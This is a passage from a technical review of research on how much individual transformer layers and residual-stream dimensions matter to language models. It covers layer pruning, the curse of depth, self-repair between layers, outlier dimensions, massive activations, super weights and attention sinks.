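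After the removal, they usually retrained the model briefly to repair the join, a step they call healing. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving on which guessing scores 25%. Scores stayed nearly level as they removed more layers, then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came at very different points:

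| Model | Share of layers removed when MMLU scores collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Without healing, the result of removing layers depends on how much the trained model relies on them, but healing makes it also depend on how easily the remaining layers adapt. Gromov and colleagues tried a cruder method that always removed the deepest layers except the last one. It worked badly before healing, but afterwards it did about as well as choosing the run of layers to remove by distance. They take this as strong evidence that the brief retraining repairs the connection between the remaining layers and does not teach the model lost knowledge.

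Men and colleagues reported a similar tolerance for layer removal without retraining. Llama 2-13B kept about 92% of its average score over a range of tests after they removed 10 of its 40 layers. Such percentages can overstate how much ability remains, because a model that only guesses still earns points. The intact Llama 2-7B scored 45.39 on MMLU, so a model that guessed at random and scored 25 would count as retaining 55% of its performance.

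Both studies also contained evidence that the removed layers were doing something. Men and colleagues deleted progressively more layers from a compressed copy of Llama 2-7B and measured both perplexity and MMLU:

| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.03 | 43.17 |
| 28 | 10.24 | 41.62 |
| 24 | 22.29 | 41.68 |
| 23 | 40.78 | 43.35 |

With nine layers removed, the model answered MMLU questions as well as before but predicted ordinary text far worse. It also lost most of its ability to summarise. When Men and colleagues removed 27% of Llama 2-7B, its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The 13-billion-parameter models' scores fell less, with Llama 2-13B dropping from 23.45 to 17.59.

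Gromov and colleagues found that pruning Llama 2-70B immediately lowered its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. They suggest that shallow layers store knowledge while deep ones help with reasoning. Later studies examined this idea by varying the task and scoring method.

### The task and the way of scoring it

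In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the same MMLU questions in three ways. They compared the probabilities of the answer options, evaluated the probabilities of continuations token by token, or let the model write until it gave an answer. With both kinds of probability scoring, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

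The same layer could look dispensable or necessary on the same questions, depending on how the researchers collected the answers. An importance profile therefore depends on the test and the scoring method as well as the model.

The task made a difference too, as these results for LLaMA-3.1-8B show. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1.

| Task | Layers whose removal did most harm | Largest fall in accuracy |
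|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value from a list of pairs | First few | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | Early | 0.3 |
| MathQA, multiple-choice mathematics | Early, with some losses in the middle | 0.06 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | Early and middle | About 0.6 or more |

The contrast between looking up a value and solving a written problem could reflect specialisation, but it could also arise because the tasks differ in difficulty and answer length. A weakened model may fail the harder task first.

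The evidence on which layers are needed for reasoning is also inconsistent. In one set of GSM8K experiments, Song and colleagues report that both Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B depend strongly on middle and deep layers. In another, they find that LLaMA-3.1-8B depends mainly on shallow and middle layers, while deep layers have a stabilising role. For Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 alone could lower accuracy by more than 0.5. Layer 35 is the model's last layer, and its importance here may be unrelated to reasoning, since removing the last layer of Llama 2-7B also damages the prediction of ordinary text. The losses at layers 6 and 23 are harder to explain by position.

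Two studies seem to conflict on HellaSwag. Song and colleagues could remove single middle or late layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B with hardly any loss, whereas Gromov and colleagues found that any amount of pruning harmed Llama 2-70B. The studies used different models and removed different numbers of layers, which could explain the difference. The same pattern would also appear if layers can substitute for one another.

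### Why pruned models can choose but not write

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, studied the gap between a model's ability to choose an answer and its ability to write one. They removed either eight attention parts or eight MLPs from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, without retraining it.

| Test | Intact model | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 MLPs |
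|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K, written solutions | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NarrativeQA, written answers about stories | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Average of five writing tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

The comparison between the last two columns is uneven because the eight MLPs contain about 1.4 billion parameters and the eight attention parts about 0.3 billion. But in both cases the model lost much more of its ability to write than of its ability to choose.

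He and colleagues explain the gap by following the damage through the read-out, where softmax turns the token scores, or logits, z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more extreme when it is low. Its usual value is 1. For a small change Δz in the logits, He and colleagues derive two approximations:

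1 − cos(z, z + Δz) ≈ |Δz⊥|² / (2|z|²)

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / (2T²)

Δz⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to the original logits. Var_p(Δz) is the variance of the changes, weighted by token probability, and q is the new set of probabilities. The first formula divides the change by the size of the logits, so a change that is small relative to them hardly lowers the cosine. The second divides the change only by the temperature, so the same change can have a large effect on the probabilities.

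For example, suppose three tokens have logits of 20, 19 and 10, and pruning changes them to 19, 20 and 10. The cosine between the two lists is about 0.999. But the first token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and the second's rises from 0.27 to 0.73, so the cosine between the two sets of probabilities is only about 0.65.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same contrast. When He and colleagues removed its attention parts or MLPs one at a time, the stream and the logits stayed very similar in most layers, but the probabilities fluctuated substantially. Multiple-choice scoring avoids much of this problem because it compares only a few option tokens, such as A, B, C and D. In most cases the researchers examined, these were not among the model's most probable tokens. Their probabilities changed less, and the same option usually stayed ahead.

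When a model writes, each error also becomes part of its input. The pruned and intact models start from the same prompt, so their first outputs are relatively similar. Once they choose different tokens, they continue from different texts and their outputs diverge further. If each token had an independent 99% chance of being acceptable, a 100-token solution would succeed only about 37% of the time. When He and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B a simple sum about selling hair clips, it still wrote the correct solution after losing four attention parts, but after losing eight it produced a meaningless string of characters.

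Softmax probably explains less of the damage than this account suggests. It never changes the ranking of the tokens, so a model that always picks the most probable token goes wrong only if pruning has already changed which logit is highest. The formulas mainly explain why similar logits don't reliably produce similar text. Errors that grow from one token to the next seem to explain the failure on long answers better.

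In an apparent exception, Gromov and colleagues found that Llama 2-70B tolerated considerable pruning on a version of MMLU that required it to write out its reasoning before answering. However, the unpruned model scored only about 43% with written reasoning and about 69% without it, so the quality of the reasoning may have had little effect on the score.

The study by He and colleagues covered only pruning without retraining, so it doesn't show how much of the ability to write retraining could restore. Men and colleagues replaced the removed layers of Llama 2-7B with small MLPs and retrained the model. Its XSum score rose from 0.67 to 4.89, still far below the original 19.40.

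### How far the results agree

The importance of the first layer is the best-replicated result. It appears in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, and in experiments that remove layers as well as those that swap them. *DepthBench* (2026), which compares several ways of connecting layers, finds that the first few layers are typically important in almost all the architectures it covers. It also warns that these layers can dominate a single score for the whole model and hide differences among the later layers.

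Several studies also find that deep layers change the direction of the stream less than early ones, and that removing a deep layer usually raises perplexity only slightly. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) reports this for a model with the common pre-norm design, which rescales the input to each part of a layer. Removing early layers from that model was catastrophic, while deeper ones were "effectively redundant". *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) links redundancy in deep layers to attention heads that put much of their weight on the marker at the start of the text. But "redundant" is too strong as a general description of deep layers, because perplexity and multiple-choice scores understate how much text generation depends on them.

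Results for the last layer vary. Removing it greatly raised perplexity in Llama 2-7B, and Gromov and colleagues advise never dropping it. In the 2023 experiment, however, only the first layer was crucial, and swapping the last two layers of GPT-2 models leaves their predictions largely unchanged.

The middle of the profile varies even more. Gromov and colleagues found unusual groups of similar layers near the start of Qwen models, which may explain why those models tolerated less pruning. Song and colleagues found that LLaMA-1 7B relied on layers 8 and 10 to look up values, but LLaMA-3.1-8B showed no such dependence on its middle layers. It is therefore unsafe to infer a layer's role in one model from the role of the same-numbered layer in another.

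Most of these results also come from models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest, Llama 2-70B, dates from 2023. The transformers that Lad, Men, Gromov, Song and their colleagues profiled are dense, meaning every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. Removing such a layer would remove different computations for different tokens, so its importance could vary widely between kinds of text, and an average would not show this.

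## Why layers differ in importance

Layers can differ in importance even if none of them has a specialised job. A layer's position, the growth of the residual stream and how other layers' outputs change when one layer is damaged can all make some layers appear more important than others. Only differences that these causes don't explain are evidence of learned roles.

### Position

Only the first layer reads the embeddings before any other layer has added to them, and all later layers learned to work with its output. If a researcher removes it, no earlier layer can supply what is missing. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, found that Qwen 2.5-7B could not write coherent text without its layer 1, nor could Llama 3.1-8B without its first two layers.

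At the other end, only the read-out follows the last layer, so no later layer can correct damage to it. Any stack of layers that turns tokens into predictions has these two boundaries, whatever happens between them.

### A growing residual stream

In the common pre-norm design, each part of a layer takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream as input but adds its output to the unscaled original. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) points out that the parts of an untrained model all add outputs of about the same size, because the rescaled copies are the same size at every depth. The stream keeps growing, so each successive addition is a smaller share of it.

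A simple calculation in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows how fast the share falls. Suppose each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the squared lengths add up. After L layers, the stream's squared length is about L, so its length is about √L.

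| Layers so far | Length of the stream | Next addition as a share of the stream | Block Influence of the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.11 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 0.03 |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 0.008 |

The last column shows Men and colleagues' score, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the stream. The score falls to less than a thirtieth of its starting value, although every layer adds the same amount to the stream. We should therefore expect low scores in the deep layers of a pre-norm model even before training.

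Training could cancel this effect by giving later layers larger parameters, but Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages large parameters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stream's variance (roughly the average squared size of its entries) accumulates with depth during training, while the attention and MLP outputs grow only moderately.

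Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth is the root cause of weak deep layers. They consider the derivative of a layer, which measures how much its output changes when its input changes slightly. In simplified form, for one part f of a pre-norm layer:

derivative ≈ 1 + f′ / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the stream (the square root of its variance), and f′ is how strongly f responds to its rescaled input. As σ grows, the second term shrinks, and the layer passes changes through almost unaltered. With f′ = 2, for example, the derivative is 2 when σ is 2 but only 1.2 when σ is 10. A layer with a derivative near 1 may still be useful, because it could add a fixed list of numbers that the read-out depends on.

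Their best evidence comes from two small models, each with 130 million parameters, that differed only in where the rescaling took place. One was pre-norm, and the other was post-norm, which rescaled the stream itself after each addition and so kept it from growing. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first did negligible harm on a test of science questions. In the post-norm model, the early layers were dispensable and the deeper ones were critical. This one design choice reversed the slope of the profile, so a downward slope can't by itself show that language requires more processing in early layers.

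Sun and colleagues also propose a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled copy in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so the copy is half as large in layer 4 and a third as large in layer 9. In a 12-layer model, this lowered the highest variance from about 175 to about 25. Removing deep layers then did more harm, and the harm varied less from layer to layer. Perplexity improved from 26.73 to 25.76, and in a model with a billion parameters from 17.02 to 15.71.

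The derivative doesn't fully explain this result, because scaling also weakens each layer's response to the stream. For layer 12, the factor multiplying f′ would be 1/√175 ≈ 0.076 without scaling and 1/(√12 × √25) ≈ 0.058 with it. With scaling, the layer should therefore be closer to passing changes straight through, unless training made f′ larger.

Other researchers have not reproduced the effect on deep layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Those with LayerNorm Scaling reached their best performance at an earlier layer than ordinary models did, which suggests that they used their later layers less. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers. The growth of the residual stream explains much of why deep layers make relatively small changes,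 but it is less clear how much it explains their low importance.

### Compensation by other layers

An importance profile measures what a model loses when a layer is ablated, after the remaining layers have responded to the change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Researchers also call this effect self-repair. McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most probable token.

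Suppose an attention layer raises the score of "Paris" from 6 to 8, and a late MLP then subtracts a quarter of the score, leaving 6. If the attention layer is removed, the MLP reduces the score from 6 to 4.5. The final score falls by only 1.5 because the MLP subtracts less. If another attention layer also responds to the removal by adding 1, the MLP reduces the score from 7 to 5.25, and the loss is just 0.75. A profile would therefore show 0.75 for a layer that normally adds 2.

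McGrath and colleagues saw these effects even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so would favour the development of backups. They also found that ablating one layer typically affected only a few later ones. Such weak links between layers are necessary for a system to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, but the strong links would also have to form groups.

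Layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed from the model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, these additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

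Unrelated additions would have an average cosine of 0. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random lists has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even a value of −0.1 is about six standard deviations below zero. Patrawala and colleagues also made a stricter comparison with pairs of outputs drawn independently from each layer's usual range, and a typical case was still about three standard deviations from that baseline. When they changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer adjusted its correction. If the next layer erases part of what a layer adds, removing that layer should reduce the model's performance less than the size of its addition suggests.

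### One estimate in many steps

Layers could overlap because they all do the same kind of work. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) distinguish two views of how a model forms a prediction. In the circuit view, components do specialised jobs along distinct pathways, while in the iterative view, each layer slightly improves a shared estimate. The researchers consider the two views compatible and cite self-repair as evidence for the iterative one. In their own experiments, on transformers that make predictions from tables of data, one layer applied repeatedly performed about as well as six separate layers.

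If each layer only refined the previous layer's output, all layers would be equally important and the profile would be flat. For example, if each of six layers halved the remaining error, the final error would be 1/64 of the original, and removing any one layer would raise it to 1/32. Refinement can therefore explain why a model still works after losing a layer, but not why one layer matters more than another.

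Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of refinement in several Llama and Qwen models, mostly using ten mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. The square-root calculation predicts a smooth decline, so it can't account for the sudden drop.

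They also skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, and hardly any on the processing of later tokens. But these layers were about as important as earlier ones for predicting the current token. The first half of the model therefore seems to gather information that is used in other layers and at other tokens, while the second half mostly refines the current token's prediction. This difference in role is learned, but it is broad and the same for all text.

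Csordás and colleagues found that the model did not rely more on its later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more reasoning steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a deep Qwen model from that of a shallower one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. They conclude that the deeper model spreads similar computations over more layers. That conclusion is based on one pair of models, and Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the general pattern because its early layers were less important than its late ones.

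### When the differences form

Ablating any one layer of an untrained model would do little damage, because a model that is only guessing has almost no performance to lose. Differences in ablation damage between layers must therefore develop during training. Deep layers make relatively smaller changes to the residual stream from the start, and training widens this gap as the stream's variance grows. In Sun and colleagues' small pre-norm model, the highest variance in the stream was roughly 5 at the first point plotted, 80 at the next and 175 at the last.

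Corrections between neighbouring layers develop during training too. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent pattern of correction in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training. By 21%, a pattern had appeared in the middle layers, and it later strengthened and spread. They did not measure how much ablating layers harmed the model over the same period, so the result doesn't show when particular layers became important.

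The way a model is trained can also change how much each layer matters. Kapl and colleagues started with shallow models and repeatedly inserted blocks of four layers copied from the middle, until the models were as deep as ordinary ones. The grown and ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters predicted text about equally well. On a small reasoning task, however, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more. Models with the same architecture and similar prediction quality can therefore divide work among their layers differently.

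Nepal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that particular layers become especially important. They studied four versions of Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They removed one layer at a time by setting its parameters to zero.

| | Qwen 2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
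|---|---|---|
| Layers most critical for mathematics | 23 | 15 and 18 |
| Fall in mathematics accuracy without critical layers | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Largest fall on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall | 10–30% | 10–30% |

The same layers were critical in nearly all the versions, on both easy and hard problems. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote fluently but usually got the mathematics wrong. Position and residual growth don't explain why losing one or two interior layers lowers accuracy much more than losing most others.

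The comparison with TriviaQA is less conclusive, because errors can build up more in a long mathematical solution than in a short factual answer. A layer that matters slightly for all kinds of text could therefore seem specialised for mathematics. Testing the same layers on long answers without mathematics would help rule this out. Nepal and colleagues also found that the way tokens cluster in the stream changes most near the critical layers. However, they call this analysis exploratory, and it used only one long prompt for each task.

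The stability across versions shows that the pattern was already present at the end of pre-training, the long initial stage of learning to predict text. Later training starts from those parameters, and moving a computation to another layer may bring little benefit. The study doesn't show whether a second pre-training run would put the critical computation in the same layer.

### A model described as an organism

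*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) describes one small model, SmolLM2-135M, as having a brainstem, a cortex, connective tissue and vestigial structures. The model has 30 layers, numbered 0 to 29, and had a perplexity of 22.60 on ten test sentences.

In the main experiment, Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights in the two neighbouring layers. The replacement layer still runs, but training never produced its weights, so the measured damage includes any harm the new layer does as well as the loss of the old one. In a second experiment, Wietrzykowski added random noise to the weights of 13 layers, one at a time.

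| Layer | Label in the study | Rise in perplexity after averaging | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Redundant | 0.0% | 38.6 |
| 1 | Input parser | 2,737% | 54.7 |
| 8 | Core reasoning | 2,396% | 58.4 |
| 11 | Model brain | 63,419% | 4,323 |
| 14 | Anti-layer | 5.0% | 19.4 |
| 17 | Anti-layer | −0.6% | 18.5 |
| 29 | Redundant | 0.0% | 1,289 |

Wietrzykowski also subtracted each layer's weights from the next layer's and found that successive differences had a correlation between −0.497 and −0.505 for all seven kinds of weight matrix. Wietrzykowski interprets this as a standing wave, in which each layer partly reverses the effect of the previous one.

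Unrelated layers would give the same number. Let a, b and c be weights at the same place in three successive layers, and suppose that they are independent and have the same variance v. The two changes are b − a and c − b. Both contain b, but with opposite signs:

covariance of the changes = −variance of b = −v

variance of each change = v + v = 2v

correlation = −v / 2v = −1/2

If b is high, the weights tend to rise before it and fall after it, without any layer compensating for another. Three layers of random numbers would behave the same way, so the measured correlation is not evidence of a wave. The correlation would be −1 if the weights alternated in sign from layer to layer, and 0 if each layer's weights were the previous layer's plus an independent change. Patrawala and colleagues did find neighbouring layers opposing each other in other models, but they measured the layers' outputs,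 for which unrelated layers would give a correlation of 0.

The claimed range of importance is also too large. Wietrzykowski puts it at more than 10^7, but the most extreme figures in the study's results, 63,419% and −0.6%, differ in size by a factor of about 10^5. Percentage rises in perplexity further exaggerate the differences between layers, because perplexity grows exponentially with the average prediction error. Replacing layer 11 raises the logarithm of perplexity by about 6.5, and replacing layer 1 raises it by about 3.3. Layer 11 is therefore about twice as important as layer 1 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 23 times as important when measured by percentage rises.

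Layers 0 and 29 each have only one neighbour, so the averaging method doesn't work for them. Their scores of exactly 0.0% probably mean Wietrzykowski did not measure them. In the noise experiment, perplexity for layer 29 rose to 1,289, the second-highest value among the 13 layers, which contradicts its "redundant" label. In another test, Wietrzykowski removed nine "redundant" layers at once, and perplexity rose above 15 million. Exactly nine layers have that label in the full results, including the first and the last. If those were the nine removed, losing the first and last layers could explain much of the increase.

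The evidence for "anti-layers", which supposedly make the model worse, is also weak. Averaging away layer 14 raised perplexity, and averaging away layer 17 improved it by only 0.6%, which is tiny for a sample of ten sentences. Adding noise seemed to help more, lowering perplexity from 22.60 to 19.4 and 18.5, but nearly all the percentages Wietrzykowski gives for the other weight changes imply an original perplexity of about 18.1. If the noise experiment also started there, noise made the model slightly worse in both layers.

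Wietrzykowski then trained a 12-layer model in six stages based on embryonic development, giving most training to the layers expected to be critical. Its loss was 0.127, compared with 0.599 for an ordinarily trained model. The lower loss doesn't validate the map of layers, because the staged schedule might have helped whichever layers came first. A fairer comparison would have used the same stages with the layers' labels shuffled.

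Even allowing for these objections, layer 11 is unusually fragile. Averaging and noise both damaged it far more than any other layer they were applied to, and perplexity was still 175.9 after 200 steps of retraining. Layer 12 lost only 6.3% under averaging. Like the critical layers that Nepal and colleagues found, layer 11 is well inside the model, where neither position nor residual growth predicts such a peak. But perplexity on ten sentences shows only that this model predicts those sentences very badly when the layer's weights are disturbed. It can't show that the layer is responsible for reasoning, let alone that it is the model's brain.

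## Uneven importance across dimensions

Unlike layers, the dimensions of the residual stream have no order, so position can't make one matter more than another. Yet removing one or two particular dimensions can ruin a model, while removing almost any others makes hardly any difference. This looks like better evidence of organised structure than differences in importance between layers, but it depends on a choice of coordinates that may be arbitrary.

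### Outlier dimensions

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) ablated dimensions in models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words. Each layer of these models ends by multiplying every dimension of its output by a learned factor and adding a learned constant. Setting a dimension's factor and constant to zero in every layer removes that dimension. In a 12-layer model, that means changing just 24 parameters. The table gives the models' cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity.

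| Removed | BERT-base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.30 | 1.99 |
| One ordinary dimension, on average | 2.31 | 2.03 |
| The most damaging dimension | 3.33 | 5.23 |
| Two random dimensions, on average | 2.31 | 2.00 |
| Both outlier dimensions | 4.53 | 7.85 |

For RoBERTa, losing both outliers raises perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600.

BERT-base's outliers, dimensions 308 and 381, also seemed to be specialised. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned the model on several tasks and then removed each dimension separately. Removing 308 lowered its score for judging how similar two sentences are by 23.4 points, and its score for judging grammar by only 2.2. Removing 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation. But when the researchers removed either dimension before fine-tuning, both scores fell by less than one point. The tasks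 therefore didn't need these dimensions, although the fine-tuned models had come to rely on them. Two published copies of BERT-base also had their outliers in different places.

In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) encountered the same problem while trying to store larger models in less memory. A common method rounds each number to one of 255 levels, spaced according to the largest number present. One very large value can put the levels so far apart that many small values are rounded to zero. If the largest is 60, for example, the levels are about 0.47 apart, and a value of 0.2 becomes zero.

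"LLM.int8(): 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for Transformers at Scale" (Dettmers et al., 2022) counts a dimension as an outlier if its values have a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, each passage of text produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six dimensions. Setting those six dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while removing six random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

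### Massive activations and super weights

Some values are far larger still. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines massive activations as single values in the stream that exceed 100 and are roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In Llama 2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four such values occurred at a time, in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Neither dimension was an outlier by Dettmers and colleagues' definition, because its values were huge at only a few tokens.

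Setting the four values to zero where they first appeared made perplexity too large to compute and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%. Setting each one to its own average over many texts changed almost nothing, so the later layers rely on them as constants.

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced the massive activation in Llama-7B to one parameter in an early MLP. They call this parameter a super weight. Multiplying a fairly large neuron output by it produces the massive activation in the residual stream.

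| Llama-7B | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7.08 | 70.1% |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 7.57 | 69.2% |
| Without the super weight | 763.65 | 35.1% |
| Without it, but with the massive activation restored | 476.23 | 50.1% |

Without the super weight, the model favoured very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

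Yu and colleagues estimate that restoring the activation recovers about 42% of the lost quality, so the super weight must also act in other ways. The true figure may be lower, because the restored model's scores on two of the seven tests match the intact model's to the second decimal place. Such a close match is hard to believe when perplexity is still 476, and it may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%.

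### Models that don't depend on them

Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test with zeros and averages on many more models. These are perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
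| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Massive activations are not necessarily important to a model's performance, and their effect can differ even within a model family. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of Gemma 3-4B from 6.88 to 172 but barely affected the 12-billion-parameter version. OLMo 2-7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse when these activations were set to zero.

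Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, ran a similar test on super weights. They zeroed the published super weights of five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size alone had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse does not happen in every model. However, the second group may have had super weights that were missed by selecting on size, since Llama-7B's super weight is not its largest weight.

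Their training experiments show that a trained model can depend heavily on weights that are poor choices for further training. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, close to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the MLPs' output matrices instead raised accuracy to 64.2%.

### How the huge values arise and what they do

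Massive activations occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no token contains information useful to that head. In that case, the weight often goes to the first token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how massive activations produce sinks. In Llama 2-7B, the second layer's MLP adds the massive activations to the residual stream. The middle layers leave them almost unchanged, and the 31st layer's MLP cancels them by adding roughly equal values of opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in one layer, although in Phi-2 and OPT they build up over many.

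Most recent models have MLPs that compute two weighted sums for each neuron and multiply them, after passing one through a non-linear function. The output can therefore grow with the square of the input. For a dimension with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues derive this approximation:

output ≈ λ × (s · h)²

Here h is the rescaled stream entering the MLP, s is a direction that triggers all the affected dimensions together, and λ is a large number. Doubling the component of h along s quadruples the output.

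The first token reliably triggers massive activations because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear operation to it in every text, which pushes its stream towards s. In the seven models tested, over 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when they came first, but rarely did so later in the text.

The next layer rescales the stream before using it. Suppose two tokens have the streams (1000, 500, 1, −2) and (1000, 500, −3, 1). Dividing each by the root mean square of its entries, about 559, gives roughly (1.79, 0.89, 0.00, 0.00) for both. The small entries, which were the only difference between the tokens, are now close to zero. Tokens with massive activations therefore have nearly identical keys, and a head can learn queries that give this fixed key a high score by default.

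Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether models need the huge values by training 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their rescaling. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Rescaling | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Rescaling each part's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
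| Squashing every entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Attention sinks formed without massive activations, and the models predicted text just as well. In another experiment, adding gates that could turn down the attention output removed both sinks and massive activations with little effect on perplexity. A trained model may fail when its massive activations are removed, even though a model trained differently can work without them.

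Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this explanation in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. The squared formula assumes that the non-linear function leaves its input nearly unchanged, which was approximately true in only one of the six models they examined. They found a simpler trigger, a single dimension of the MLP's input, which is dimension 894 in Llama 3.2-1B. In one example, its value was 8.8 for the first token, while that token's other input dimensions were all below 2 in magnitude.

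They tested the trigger by feeding the MLP random numbers. Moving the largest number to dimension 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to dimension 0 or 1742 did not. The MLP's weights help explain why. When dimension 894 is large, one neuron out of 8,192 dominates the output, and that neuron writes mainly to the dimensions where massive activations appear. This is stronger evidence than an ablation score because it shows what causes the activations and how.

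### Rotating the residual stream

The difficulty with all these results is that the same model can be written in other coordinates. Let Q be a rotation, and let Qᵀ be the reverse rotation, so that QᵀQx = x for any stream x. Replace every x with Qx, and change the matrices that read from and write to the stream:

new reading matrix = W_read Qᵀ

new writing matrix = Q W_write

A reading matrix now computes W_read QᵀQx = W_read x, so the neurons and attention heads receive exactly the same inputs as before. Their outputs enter the stream in rotated form:

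Qx + Q f(x) = Q(x + f(x))

The new stream remains the rotated version of the old one through all the layers. Rotating the embeddings at the start and reversing the rotation in the read-out matrix leaves the token scores unchanged.

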